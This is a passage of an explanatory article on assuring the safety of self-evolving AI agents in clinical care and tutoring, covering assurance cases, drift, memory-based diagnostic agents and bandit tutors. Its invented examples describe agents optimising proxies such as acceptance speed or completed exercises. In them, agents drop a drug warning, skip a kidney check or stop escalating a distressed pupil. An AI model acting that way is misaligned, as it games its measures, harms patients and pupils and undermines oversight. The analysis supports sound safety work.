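# Self-evolving agents in healthcare and education: assuring safety when behaviour changes after release

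## What changes when a released system keeps learning

A self-evolving agent is an AI system that changes itself as it works. It may save a lesson from a case that went badly, rewrite its own instructions or build a new software tool, and it carries the change over to the next patient or pupil. Its appeal is that it can improve with use, whereas an ordinary agent repeats its mistakes. Most clinical and teaching agents of this kind are still research systems. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 300 studies, calls self-evolution in the clinic an "aspirational frontier".

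A system that keeps learning is hard to vouch for because safety tests only show how it behaved when it was tested. Suppose a hospital tests and approves an agent in March, and by June the agent has written several hundred lessons into its memory. The March results are still accurate for the version that was tested, but nobody has tested the version now used with patients.

Existing rules offer little help because they were designed for fixed products. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI* that medical-device regulation assumes a maker can establish safety at one moment and that performance then stays stable on the market. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) similarly criticises conventional clinical-safety methods for assuming stable and repeatable logic. Many AI systems don't meet that assumption even before they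 learn anything new, since the same input can produce different outputs.

### Agent, configuration, self-evolving agent

An agent is software that pursues a goal over several steps. It is usually built around a large language model, a program trained on text to produce text. Other software lets the agent read information, plan, call tools such as a records database, and act on the results. Zhu and colleagues divide a medical agent into perception, reasoning, planning, memory, tool use and reflection on its own actions. They stress that it never observes the patient's condition directly. It works from images, reports and tool outputs, so its evidence is incomplete.

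An agent's configuration is everything that determines its behaviour at a given moment: the model, the prompts (its standing instructions), the memory, the tools, the workflow (the order of steps and hand-offs) and the constraints (rules that block certain outputs). The validated version is the configuration on which testers gathered the safety evidence.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, defines an agent as self-evolving when its own observations, actions, feedback or execution records update something it reuses, so that its later behaviour changes. A program that looks up passages in a fixed library of guidelines does not qualify, because nothing it does alters the library. Nor does a model that changes only when engineers retrain it, because that update happens outside the agent's own loop.

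Chen and colleagues write the agent at step *t* as A(t) = (Θ, M, T, W), where Θ is the model parameters, M the memory and context, T the tools and skills, and W the workflow. In each cycle, the agent works on a task, leaves a record and receives feedback. An update mechanism turns the record and feedback into a set of possible changes, and a selection rule picks one or none. The system then commits, revises, ignores or quarantines the choice, and the result is A(t+1). If A(0) is the validated version, A(1) and every later version lack evidence of their own until someone tests them.

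The selection step deserves the most attention. The selection rule scores each possible change by some measure of usefulness, and it should also check whether the change is permitted. Chen and colleagues insist on keeping these two checks separate, because success on one task is evidence that a lesson was useful there, but it doesn't mean the system is permitted to apply that lesson everywhere.

### Two invented examples

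A heart-failure clinic might use an agent that reads blood tests, blood pressure, weight and reported symptoms, and proposes medication changes. A nurse or doctor accepts, edits or rejects each proposal. After every case, the agent writes a lesson into its experience memory, which it searches when a similar patient appears.

The other example is an algebra tutor for 13-year-olds. It chooses problems, gives hints and comments on pupils' working. It also keeps notes on each pupil and revises its own teaching instructions based on what seems to work well.

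| What changes | Heart-failure agent | Algebra tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | A lesson that fast dose increases go well, drawn mostly from younger patients, reaches a frail patient with failing kidneys. Possible harm: very low blood pressure, a fall, dangerous potassium levels. | A note made after one bad week marks a pupil as weak at fractions. The pupil gets easy problems for the rest of the term. |
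| Prompts | The agent shortens its proposals because clinicians accept short ones faster. A warning about a drug interaction drops out. | The tutor reveals the first step sooner because pupils then finish more exercises. They finish more and learn less. |
| Tools | A dose calculator that the agent wrote for itself confuses two units. | A home-made answer checker rejects correct but unusual solutions. |
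| Workflow | The agent skips a kidney-function check that seldom altered its proposals. | The tutor stops forwarding worrying messages to a teacher who rarely replied. A distressed pupil goes unnoticed. |
| Weights | Training on clinicians' approvals reproduces a local habit of undertreating older women. | Training on pupils' ratings rewards praise over correction. |

Several of these changes are hard to catch because they would register as improvements on whatever the agent measures, such as acceptance, speed or completed exercises. None of them has to start with bad information. "This patient tolerated a double dose increase" is a harmless remark in one patient's notes, but if it becomes a rule in the prompt, it applies to every patient in the clinic. Chen and colleagues describe this as the characteristic failure of self-evolving agents, in which legitimate information becomes unsafe because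 an update gives it more persistence, authority or scope than it had when it was valid.

### Four sources of changed behaviour

The agent's learning is one of four reasons a released system may behave differently from the tested one. The other three also affect systems that do not learn.

A supplier may replace the underlying model. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, report on Hyperscribe, a deployed agent that turns the audio of a consultation into entries in the patient's record. Its maker, Canvas Medical, compared seven versions on 823 cases against scoring criteria written by clinicians. The median score stayed at 83 to 84% through three rounds of work on prompts, output format and the detection of instructions. The next version used newer foundation models and scored 94.7%, while the lower quartile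 rose from 58.5% to 81.0%. This is a maker's account of its own product, and the timing alone does not prove that the new models caused the improvement, but the largest change in scores coincided with a change in a component that the maker buys in. The maker measured this improvement before release, whereas a hospital that reaches its model through a supplier's service might get a decline in performance and learn of it from complaints.

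The population may change. Lee and colleagues cite calibration drift, in which a model's predicted risks gradually stop matching the rates at which events occur. Researchers have documented this drift in models that predict acute kidney injury, and it can happen without retraining. The heart-failure clinic might start to accept sicker patients, or a new drug might enter routine use. A year group that has never covered negative numbers might start using the tutor.

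Users may also come to rely on the system differently. In *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis*, Jia, Verrill and colleagues (2025) studied Paige Prostate Suite, software that marks suspicious tissue on biopsy slides, at hospitals of England's National Health Service (NHS). One hazard is that the software correctly flags a slide as cancerous but points to the wrong spot. They judged this hazard negligible because pathologists search the rest of the slide themselves, but added that the rating would have to change if pathologists searched less carefully over time. An earlier retrospective study gives some support for this concern. One pathologist changed a correct verdict of cancer to benign after the software highlighted a benign patch, though this was before the maker added a map of all suspicious areas. Pupils might similarly come to rely on the tutor if they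 discover that typing "I don't know" twice produces the answer.

Drift is a change in performance that occurs even if the system stays the same, and it can come from changes in the population or in the users. These call for different remedies, since recalibrating a model doesn't make users read its output more carefully. In a self-evolving agent, the sources of change also affect one another. If busy clinicians begin to accept proposals without reading them, and the agent treats acceptance as success, it learns from approvals that no longer show whether the proposals were good.

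### Locked software, periodic updates and continuous learning

Freezing the system removes only the first source, but it remains the normal practice in medicine. Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025), in *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, describe the usual pattern as linear, meaning that developers train a model, evaluate it, lock its parameters and release it. Developers could update the model periodically, but Rosenthal and colleagues found few examples of this. Paige Prostate Suite's algorithm, for example, stays fixed after release, with no adjustment for individual hospitals, and an updated algorithm needs a new review.

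With periodic updates, engineers collect data and complaints, prepare a new version, test it and then release it. Hyperscribe works this way. Continuous learning changes the system in near real time, perhaps after every case.

Rosenthal and colleagues argue for moving towards the continuous end. In what they call dynamic deployment, training, use and monitoring happen together inside a clinical trial designed to adapt. They point to a precedent in early-stage drug trials, where for more than thirty years statisticians have used each patient's result to update the rule that assigns the next patient to a trial arm. The precedent is narrow, because such a rule has only a handful of parameters and a statistician can work out in advance how it will behave. Nobody can do that for a language model with a growing memory. Rosenthal and colleagues concede that the risks may outweigh the benefits in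 surgical robotics, or where no human stands between the system and the patient.

The practical objection to continuous learning is that it creates too many versions to test. Shah and colleagues put the computing cost of testing one Hyperscribe version at about $3,600, on top of 919 hours of clinicians' time, mostly to write the scoring criteria. That is affordable for seven versions. If the heart-failure agent saved a lesson after each of 40 cases a day, running the same test on every resulting configuration would cost $144,000 a day in computing. The number of versions can also grow with the number of users, since a tutor that keeps separate notes on 900 pupils is running 900 configurations at the same time.

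One compromise is to let the agent learn continuously but release updates periodically. What it learns accumulates as candidate updates, which engineers freeze and test, and none reaches patients or pupils until it passes. The agent improves more slowly, and somebody has to decide how large a batch to test at once, but these drawbacks seem acceptable for knowledge shared across users. The scheme works badly for notes on individual pupils, because a tutor needs to remember yesterday's lesson before next month's release. The maker instead has to limit what those notes may influence.

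### The assurance case

An assurance case is the standard way for engineers to explain why they believe a dangerous system is acceptably safe. It is called a safety case when safety is the only concern. It consists of a claim about the system in a stated use, an argument that breaks the claim into smaller ones, and evidence for each of the smallest. According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), British nuclear regulators adopted the method in 1965 after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and the offshore oil and rail industries followed after their own disasters. In England, the NHS clinical-safety standard DCB0160 requires a safety case.

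The case that Jia and colleagues built for Paige Prostate Suite shows how such a case is structured. Their top claim is that sufficient controls exist for the risks of using the software in the hospital. They traced the path of a biopsy from patient to report, found eight hazards, and grouped these into four sub-claims. One sub-claim concerns missed cancers, for which the controls include model testing, clinical validation, user training and additional laboratory tests on the tissue. The structure is good, but the published case is unfinished because the bottom of the diagram, where the evidence belongs, has markers for material that hospital teams still have to supply.

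Writing a safety case forces people to state assumptions they would otherwise leave unspoken, as *Artificial intelligence in health care* notes, and others can then challenge them. It is less certain whether this makes systems safer. Habli and colleagues favour the method but acknowledge that robust evidence of its effectiveness is lacking and that it can become a paperwork exercise. The review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft drew attention to that danger.

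For locked software, the top claim of an assurance case can be "this version is safe for this use". A self-evolving agent's first update, even a harmless one, makes that claim out of date because the evidence is about a version no longer in use. In the traditional view, as Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) summarise it in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, a presentation from NASA's Ames Research Center, an argument that needs an update after the system enters operation was invalid to begin with. By that standard, no self-evolving agent could have a valid assurance case for longer than a day or so.

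The top claim in Habli and colleagues' template is that the system is "sufficiently safe throughout its entire operational life". This covers the whole period of use but doesn't specify which version of the system it refers to. For a self-evolving agent, the claim has to be that every version that can reach a user stays within tested limits. This includes a dangerous version that happens not to meet a vulnerable patient, because only luck prevented harm. The limits specify which patients and drugs are covered, how large a dose change is allowed, the minimum performance, and how much checking by clinicians the tests assumed. If the patient population changes or clinicians stop checking, the system can leave its limits even if its configuration stays the same.

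Test results for one version are no longer enough to support the new claim, so the assurer also has to examine the process that produces versions. The claim depends mainly on six sub-claims.

1. Changes are known. Someone can list every part that may change, including the supplier's model, and can reconstruct the configuration that advised on a given patient on a given day.
2. Changes are bounded. The heart-failure agent may add lessons about how to phrase a proposal, say, but cannot edit the rule that blocks certain drugs when potassium is high.
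3. Changes are tested. Each candidate update passes before adoption, as part of the whole configuration, on cases unlike those it came from as well as on similar ones.
4. Changes reach users gradually. A few patients or classes meet an update first, under rules agreed beforehand for stopping.
5. The system is under watch. Monitoring picks up harm and drift soon enough for someone to act, whichever of the four sources produced them.
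6. Changes are reversible. Staff can restore an earlier configuration, memory included.

None of these is strong enough alone. For example, if a new lesson endangers one heart-failure patient in 2,000, a random test set of 823 cases, the size of Hyperscribe's, would contain no such patient about two times in three. If testing misses the problem, gradual release limits how many people are exposed, monitoring may find it, and rollback ends it. The last sub-claim, on rollback, is probably the weakest at present. Chen and colleagues found little evidence on repairing later lessons and rules derived from a bad one, and restoring last month's memory cannot undo a dose that a patient has already taken. The first sub-claim matters most, because nobody can test or reverse a change they do not know about.

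### What work on through-life safety cases offers

The idea of maintaining a safety case throughout a system's life predates language models. UK Ministry of Defence policy requires project teams to establish and maintain safety cases throughout a product's life (ASEMS, *Safety Cases*, 2023). Maintaining them is the hard part. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* observes that standards demand revision but offer little advice on how to do it, although one change can force many others in a "ripple effect". A new underlying model in the heart-failure agent, for instance, would cast doubt on the old test results, the training that taught nurses which mistakes to expect, and the alarm thresholds that engineers set from the old model's error rates.

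Researchers have proposed dynamic safety cases for this problem. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* sets out principles and a life cycle, with an example from aviation, and Denney and colleagues have since worked on extending the safety case to cover operational updates. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, on robots that work beside people, examines whether engineers can monitor a system, assess what they see and update the case, and reports that practical applications are still scarce. However, a review of machine learning in production, *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), found parts of the idea in use in research projects. One automotive project pairs its safety case with a monitor that detects inputs unlike the training data. Other work links monitoring to certification, so that changed conditions trigger a new safety evaluation.

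Clinical work has concentrated on getting a system safely into the clinic. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* applied a life-cycle method to the AI Clinician, which recommends treatment for sepsis. Jia and colleagues started from the point where a system enters the hospital. They compared the hazards they found in use with the maker's list from development, which produced four more precisely defined hazards and showed that one known hazard carried less risk than before. This step would transfer well to a changing system, and an assurer could repeat it after each batch of updates. However, their analysis was qualitative because they lacked operational data, and they leave through-life safety to future research.

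Liu and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents*, come closest to the heart-failure agent. Their concern is that a series of individually reasonable actions can add up to danger. In their example an agent looks after a traveller who takes the blood thinner warfarin. It postpones a blood test, continues the dose, reports that the last result was fine and closes the task, and with that it removes the only reminder that the test is overdue. An agent that has not changed at all can thus become unsuitable for a particular patient. Liu and Liu propose a "trajectory safety case" with four groups of claims:

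- what the agent may do, and when its authority shrinks or ends;
- what record survives of its actions and of the tasks still open, including across model updates;
- who supervises it, and how a clinician takes over;
- what evidence continues to arrive from testing and surveillance.

The framework is conceptual, and its authors say that nobody has validated it prospectively. The published cases and proposals are also clinical or industrial, so applying them to a school's algebra tutor is an extrapolation. Liu and Liu propose that the developer supply evidence for each version and that the health system own and maintain the case for its own site. That division suits software that the developer ships in numbered releases. But a self-evolving agent records what it learns at the hospital, and by the end of the first week it is running a version that the developer has never seen.

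## How clinical agents learn from their own cases

Anyone vouching for that new version has to know how the agent learns from a case and how it applies the lesson to the next patient. Published designs differ on both points. An agent may learn from the confirmed diagnosis or from another model's assessment of its work, and it may store the result as a note, a rule in its prompt or a score attached to an older note. Zhu and colleagues consider memory arguably the most mature form of clinical self-evolution, and all four systems compared here use it.

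### DxEvolve: from one patient to a stored lesson

*Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DxEvolve, a research agent that diagnoses acute abdominal pain. It is built around a language model whose weights never change. The agent starts with the patient's history and has to request all other findings, which come from a real, anonymised record. Its instructions require it to request a physical examination, a laboratory test and a scan, and to search guidelines and its own memory, before it gives a diagnosis.

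The paper prints one case in full. An elderly man with diabetes woke at 3 a.m. with sharp pain on the right side of his abdomen. The agent requested a physical examination, which found tenderness below the right ribs, and then blood tests, which showed normal liver enzymes and a normal white-cell count. An ultrasound scan showed gallstones and a widened bile duct. The agent then searched its memory using a short description of the patient. The search returned a lesson, based on an elderly woman with gallstones, to diagnose an inflamed gallbladder on the ultrasound findings even if the blood tests are normal. The agent next ordered an MRI scan of the bile ducts, which showed a swollen gallbladder wall. After looking up a guideline and some research abstracts, it correctly diagnosed an inflamed gallbladder caused by gallstones.

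In this log, the memory query at step four mentions the swollen gallbladder wall, which first appears in the results of step five. The query also mentions a raised white-cell count, although the count was normal. Someone may have rearranged the trace for print, or the agent may have guessed. Either way, an assurer can't tell from the log what information the agent had when it consulted its memory, and so can't tell how much the memory contributed.

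Ren and colleagues call a stored lesson a "diagnostic cognition primitive". It is a short text in three parts: the kind of patient it applies to, which tests to order, and how to weigh the findings. The model writes it after the case ends, when it receives the correct diagnosis, automatic feedback on missing or unnecessary tests, and a list of the tests the treating doctors ordered. The prompt forbids treatment advice. If the agent got the diagnosis wrong, the prompt includes an instruction to treat the earlier reasoning as a negative example.

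One printed lesson comes from such an error. A woman with several past abdominal operations had pain on her right side, and the agent diagnosed a bowel obstruction from scar tissue when she had an inflamed gallbladder. The lesson sensibly warns against assuming obstruction because of past surgery, but it also calls obstruction a "common misdiagnosis" on the basis of this one case. The template encourages such labels because they help retrieval. A mistake that happened once enters the memory as a frequent one, which is a small example of the widening of scope that Chen and colleagues describe.

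To retrieve lessons, the software converts the agent's query and the stored patient descriptions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and returns the closest matches. A lesson from a similar patient may still not apply to the current one. The agent has instructions to ignore lessons that conflict with the current patient's findings, but this safeguard depends on the model following them.

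Ren and colleagues tested DxEvolve on MIMIC-CDM, a set of 2,400 records from a Boston hospital, using 2,000 cases to fill its memory and 400 for testing. Averaged over several language models, accuracy was 11.2% higher than that of an earlier published agent and 9.1% higher than that of DxEvolve without its memory. On 293 records from a Chinese hospital, the memory improved accuracy by only about 5%. In the much-quoted comparison with doctors, DxEvolve scored 90.4% and the doctors 88.8%, a difference of about one patient in the 80 cases used. The doctors also had the full record from the start, and the researchers don't regard the comparison as head-to-head.

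The first 1,000 cases raised accuracy by 8.97%, and the next 1,000 by only 0.9%. If a hospital wants a clinician to read every lesson, the second thousand cases would double the work for little extra accuracy. However, two physicians who rated a sample of 40 lessons scored the later ones slightly higher (4.47 against 4.17 out of 5), so it may be better to prune the memory than to stop adding to it.

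In these tests, the researchers filled the memory from one group of patients, froze it and tested it on another, so the published accuracy applies to a fixed version. For the Chinese records, they also tested each memory only with the model that had written it, so those results don't show whether lessons still help when the model changes. They emphasise that clinicians can inspect, correct or delete lessons, but describe no step at which anyone approves a lesson before the agent reuses it.

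### Three other designs

EvoClinician (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rewrites its own prompt and memory after each case, using grades for every question it asked and every test it ordered. SEA (Li, Du and Guo, *Joint Optimization of Reasoning and Dual-Memory for Self-Learning Diagnostic Agent*, 2026) keeps recent cases in a short-term store and condenses older ones into general rules. GSEM (Han, Fan and colleagues, 2026) links its lessons in a graph and gives each one a reliability score that changes with results.

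| System | Learning signal | What changes | Test cases | Gain | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DxEvolve | Correct diagnosis, automatic feedback, treating doctors' test orders | Memory | 400 records from Boston, 293 from China | 9.1% from memory in Boston, about 5% in China | Two physicians rated 40 lessons afterwards |
| EvoClinician | One model's score for the diagnosis, the cost of the tests, another model's grade for each action | Prompt and memory | 915 published cases, with simulated patients | 9.1 to 11.6 points over a fixed prompt, 1.4 to 1.9 over the next best method | None described |
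| SEA | In training, right or wrong diagnoses and a penalty for a full short-term store; in use, feedback such as the right answer | Weights in training, then memory only | Published case reports; a stream of emergency-room cases | 15.2 points over the best rival on separate cases; 72.1% on the stream, against 59.1% for a trained model without memory | One physician rated rules afterwards |
| GSEM | Whether the answer was correct | Reliability scores and links; it can also add lessons | 329 diagnosis and 148 treatment cases | Learning during use cut wrong diagnoses from 19 to between 7 and 10 | None described |

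Assurers should examine the learning signal first, because the agent will pursue whatever the signal rewards. When He et al. graded EvoClinician's actions only by how much useful information they produced, ignoring cost, the diagnostic score hardly changed (58.6 instead of 59.8 out of 100), but the average cost of a case rose from 1,275 to 1,510 units. The diagnostic score alone would not have revealed the extra testing. Assurers should therefore ask for the exact scoring rule and work out what behaviour would score well without helping patients.

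SEA's rule is simple enough to check by hand. In training, the reward for each case is

r = λ₁ × (±5) − λ₂ × 3n/K,

where the agent gets +5 for a correct diagnosis and −5 for a wrong one, n is the number of cases in the short-term store and K is its capacity. The weight λ₁ grows during training while λ₂ shrinks, so the agent first learns to condense old cases and then to diagnose well. No term measures whether a rule is true. A false rule costs the agent something only if it leads to a wrong diagnosis. Memory can also do damage: with both stores but no penalty for a full one, accuracy was 47%, compared with 77% for a version that had no memory.

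GSEM's reliability scores look like probabilities, but they aren't. A new lesson gets its first score from a few trial cases, through a formula that squeezes the results towards the middle. With five trials, a lesson that fails every time starts at about 0.35 and one that succeeds every time starts at about 0.60. After each later case, the score changes by

0.1 × (the lesson's share of the credit) × (the result, from −1 to +1).

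If the agent retrieved five lessons, the top-ranked one gets about 30% of the credit, so a clear failure lowers its score by only 0.03. A lower score makes a lesson less likely to be retrieved again but doesn't remove it. These updates never change a lesson's text, so a clinician who has approved the wording doesn't need to reread it, although the lesson's influence may still grow.

EvoClinician limits the number of rules in its prompt. When the prompt exceeds the limit, it removes or merges the rules that the grader has cited least in recent cases. The grader will seldom cite a warning about a rare danger, so that warning could be among the first removed. Assurers should therefore include deletions among the changes they examine.

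The reported gains also need careful reading. EvoClinician can change after every case, so its average score of 59.8 with its strongest model covers up to 915 successive versions, and nobody measured how any single version performs. Li and colleagues report that SEA improved by 35 percentage points on the emergency-room stream, but this compares accuracy over the first 100 cases with accuracy over the first ten. Ten cases are an unreliable baseline, and GPT-5.2 gained 13 points on the same measure without any memory, which suggests that the first ten cases were hard or that chance played a part. Comparing SEA with a trained model that had no memory is more informative.

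GSEM's results suggest that more learning isn't always better. On the 329 diagnosis cases, GSEM made 19 errors before it began to learn from feedback, 9 after 50 updates, 7 after 150 and 10 after 250. The differences between the last three figures are too small to prove that performance declined. Still, they give no reason to assume that the latest version is the best, as a hospital would be doing if it adopted every update automatically.

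### How far this is from evidence about patients

These four evaluations measured whether the agent's answer matched a known one, and none involved an agent advising on a patient under care. A better match doesn't show that patients live longer, suffer fewer side effects or avoid unnecessary treatment. Han and colleagues state that GSEM is not intended for direct clinical use, and He and colleagues write that their benchmark scores don't establish clinical safety or readiness for use with patients. Ren and colleagues list prospective studies with clinicians as a next step.

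The test cases were also more constrained than those in a real hospital. Every patient in the Boston set had one of four diseases, so DxEvolve never had to recognise any other disease, or a patient with nothing seriously wrong. SEA chose from a list of 200 diagnoses that always included the right one. EvoClinician questioned a language model playing the patient. If the case file lacked a detail, that model made up a plausible answer consistent with the correct diagnosis, which may have included a clue that a real patient would not have given.

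In Agent Hospital, a project from 2024, both the doctors and the patients are simulated, and the doctors improve by treating the patients. Zhu and colleagues see this as a way for an agent to rehearse diagnostic conversations before it meets a real person. Mistakes in the simulation harm nobody, and the agent can see thousands of cases quickly. But the agent may also learn patterns that exist only in the simulator, and its success there cannot show whether it has.

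Neither Hyperscribe nor Paige Prostate Suite, the deployed products described earlier, learns from its own cases in the hospital, so neither fills the gap. Someone assessing a product developed in a simulation or on a benchmark should ask whether it still learns after installation. If the maker has frozen its memory, the product is locked software with an unusual training history, and ordinary validation methods apply.

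Real hospitals also lack the prompt, accurate feedback these experiments supplied. All four systems received the right answer, or a score based on it, soon after each case. Zhu and colleagues rank clinical signals by how long they take to arrive. A computer can check at once whether a report contradicts itself, whereas confirmation from pathology takes days to months. Patient outcomes take longer still and may have other causes. The heart-failure clinic's quickest signal would be the nurse's acceptance, which has the weakness already described.

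### A wrong lesson about potassium

A lesson that is sound for one patient can be wrong for another who looks similar. In an example from Han and colleagues' benchmark, a man's cancer had begun to shrink without further treatment, and the right decision was to keep watching it. A rival memory system retrieved a lesson about how to interpret conflicting test results, dismissed the improvement as one such conflict and recommended starting a new drug immediately. The team chose this case to show the advantages of their own system, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur.

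The same thing could happen in the heart-failure clinic. Suppose a 58-year-old woman with healthy kidneys takes spironolactone, a common heart-failure drug that can raise potassium. Her blood test shows a potassium level of 5.9 mmol/L, where the upper limit of normal is about 5. The agent proposes stopping the drug. The nurse rejects the proposal because the laboratory has noted that the sample was damaged, and damaged blood cells leak potassium. A repeat test the same day gives 4.5. The agent then writes this lesson:

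> In a stable patient on spironolactone, a single high potassium result is usually false. Continue the dose and repeat the test at the next visit.

The lesson leaves out the damaged sample and turns "the same day" into "the next visit". It also says "usually" on the basis of one patient. Two months later, the agent retrieves the lesson for an 81-year-old man with failing kidneys and a potassium level of 5.8. This time the result is real. The agent proposes continuing the drug, a busy nurse accepts, and ten days later the man is in hospital with a dangerous heart rhythm.

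DxEvolve's template excludes treatment, so it would block this lesson. GSEM does store lessons about treatment, and its scoring could let the mistake survive. Suppose the clinic counted each accepted proposal as a success, and the lesson started with a score of 0.60 and always ranked first among five. Ten acceptances would raise its score to about 0.90. If the clinic then recorded the man's admission, which the lesson had helped cause, as a failure, the score would drop only to 0.87 and the lesson would remain one of the most trusted in the memory.

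A reviewer investigating the admission would need these records:

| Record | What it shows in this case |
|---|---|
| Decision log for the man: the agent's configuration, its memory query, the lessons returned, the proposal and the nurse's response | The agent retrieved the potassium lesson just before it proposed continuing the drug |
| Origin of the lesson: source patient, date, the model and prompt that wrote it | The lesson rests on one woman with healthy kidneys |
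| Source case, including laboratory comments | The woman's sample was damaged and her repeat test was normal, and the lesson mentions neither |
| History of the lesson: edits, mergers, scores and approvals | Its score rose because nurses accepted proposals, and no clinician ever approved it |
| List of every case in which the agent retrieved the lesson | Which other patients need a check of their potassium and their dose |

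The decision log records that the agent retrieved the lesson, but not whether the lesson influenced the proposal. To find out, the reviewer can restore the agent's configuration from that day and run the case several times with the lesson and several times without it. If the agent proposes continuing the drug much more often with the lesson, the lesson probably contributed to the original proposal.

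The designs above would preserve this trail to different degrees. DxEvolve labels each lesson with its place in the sequence of cases, the diagnosis and whether the agent got the source case right. That last label would not help here if it recorded only that the woman came to no harm. EvoClinician would help more because it stores the clinical context, the action and its result with each memory entry. However, a rule in its prompt may merge lessons from several patients. SEA removes old cases from its short-term store when it condenses them into rules. Unless the hospital archives those cases separately, a reviewer would find the rule about potassium but not the laboratory's comment that explains what went wrong.

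Even a complete trail can go out of date. Zhu and colleagues recommend recording the conditions under which an agent acquired each memory, because a lesson learned on one scanner may mislead the agent after an upgrade. The same problem could arise with the clinic's blood samples. If the laboratory found a gentler way to transport them, fewer would be damaged and more of the high potassium results would be real, so the unchanged lesson about those results would become more dangerous.

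## How teaching agents learn from their pupils

A hospital can usually check a clinical agent's diagnosis eventually, against a pathology report or a repeat blood test. An algebra tutoring agent is meant to leave pupils able to solve equations without help a month later, which nobody can observe when the lesson ends. In the meantime, the agent adapts to what it can observe, such as answers, clicks and ratings.

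### Three kinds of adaptation

The most familiar kind of learning is a running estimate of what one pupil knows. Bayesian knowledge tracing, a method from the 1990s, treats each skill as either learned or not, and revises the probability that the pupil has learned it after every right or wrong answer. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues) uses a finer estimate for a Python course. The system tracks a pupil's starting level, ceiling and speed of learning, which it infers from the number of serious attempts at a problem and the quality of the pupil's conversation with a chatbot. It then sets the next problem at one of four difficulty levels. *DeepTutor* (2026) keeps a profile of the learner and a record of past sessions, and uses both when a new session starts.

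A mistake in such an estimate affects one pupil, like the one marked as weak at fractions because of a bad week. If the rule that turns answers into estimates stays fixed, testers can try it on invented pupils before release. They should also check that the estimate affects what the tutor does. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 88 studies of language-model tutors, found 20 tutors that explicitly estimated the pupil's knowledge, and only 14 of those used the estimate to choose what to do next.

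A tutor can also change its teaching policy, the rule that decides which help to give. If this term's pupils do better with one hint than another, every later pupil gets that hint. Or the tutor can save teaching strategies in a shared memory and look them up when another pupil gets stuck, much as DxEvolve does with diagnostic lessons. Changes to the policy or the shared memory alter the product for everyone, whereas updating the estimate of one pupil does not.

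Some designs store teaching experiences together with archives on individual learners, as *AgentTutor* (2026) does in its long-term memory. An assurer should check whether information from the archives can enter the teaching experiences, because a remark about one child could become advice for teaching all of them.

### A bandit with two hints

The simplest way to learn a policy is a multi-armed bandit, which takes its name from slot machines. The algorithm has several options with unknown payoffs and has to find the best one while it is already using them. For each hint *a*, the tutor keeps N(a), the number of pupils who have received it, and Q(a), the average reward so far. When another pupil responds, the tutor adds one to N(a) and then calculates

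Q(a) ← Q(a) + (r − Q(a)) / N(a),

where r is the reward, here 1 if the pupil's next attempt is right and 0 if it is wrong. The tutor usually gives the hint with the higher Q. One time in ten, say, it picks at random, so that it keeps learning about both.

Suppose pupils are stuck on 3x + 5 = 20. The tutor can show the first step ("Subtract 5 from both sides") or ask a question ("What could you undo first?"). Of the ten pupils shown the step so far, eight solved the equation, so its Q is 0.80. Of the ten asked the question, six did, so its Q is 0.60. An eleventh pupil sees the step and still gets the equation wrong, which lowers the step's Q to 0.80 + (0 − 0.80)/11 = 0.73. The step still has the higher Q, and the tutor will continue to show it to about 19 pupils in 20.

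Each new pupil changes Q less than the one before. If the step still had a Q of 0.80 after 1,000 pupils, one more failure would lower it by less than 0.001. This protects the tutor from chance results, but the tutor would also respond slowly to a year group with different needs.

Suppose the success rates settle at 80% for the step and 60% for the question. A week later the pupils take a short test without hints, and 40% of those who saw the step solve a similar equation, compared with 60% of those who had the question. The tutor has no access to the test results, so it continues to show the step. Each hint leads by 20 percentage points on one measure, so if the designers added the test to the reward, the tutor would favour the hint that did better on whichever measure had more weight. The update rule works as intended in both cases, so an assurer who checks only the algorithm will miss the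 problem.

### What a bandit learned from a million pupils

*Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues, 2025) describes a bandit algorithm in real use, which chooses help for pupils in the free online science courses of CK-12, an American non-profit. When a pupil answers a question incorrectly, the system shows a hint, a paragraph from the lesson, definitions or other help, and the pupil tries again. For several months the system chose the help at random, which let the researchers compare the options fairly.

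One biology question shows the same conflict as the algebra example. After reading a paragraph from the lesson, 77% of pupils got the question right on the second try, compared with 69% after a one-line hint. But the pupils who got the hint finished the session with a higher estimated ability (0.195 against 0.088). With more than 900 pupils per option, the difference in second-try results is clear, but the difference in estimated ability could still be due to chance. Two other pieces of help for this question, both written by experts, left pupils less likely to correct their answer than no help at all.

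The team settled on a mixed reward:

0.4 × (right on the second try) + 0.6 × (estimated ability at the end of the session).

By this measure, the hint does slightly better than the paragraph. In a live comparison over 166,000 practice sessions, the learned policy beat random choice in all six courses. In biology, the share of correct second attempts rose from 58.5% to 68.3%, and the share of sessions in which pupils reached the target of ten correct answers rose from 67.6% to 71.2%. Random choice is a weak baseline, but on the earlier data the policy also did better than always showing a paragraph. All these outcomes were measured during the practice sessions.

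This system is much easier to assure than an agent that writes its own lessons. People wrote every piece of help, so the algorithm can pick a poor hint but cannot invent one. Schmucker and colleagues also trained the policy on stored data before releasing it, which is the compromise between continuous learning and periodic release described earlier. They now plan to have generative AI write new help and to let the policy learn during live use, which they acknowledge can produce more false discoveries. Either change would weaken the case for the system's safety.

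A single school would struggle to copy the method. In an earlier bandit experiment that Schmucker and colleagues cite, each piece of help had an average of 6.5 observations, and the bandit did only slightly better than random choice. The algebra tutor, with 900 pupils spread over hundreds of questions, could easily have too few observations as well and change its policy in response to noise.

### Tutors that write their own strategies

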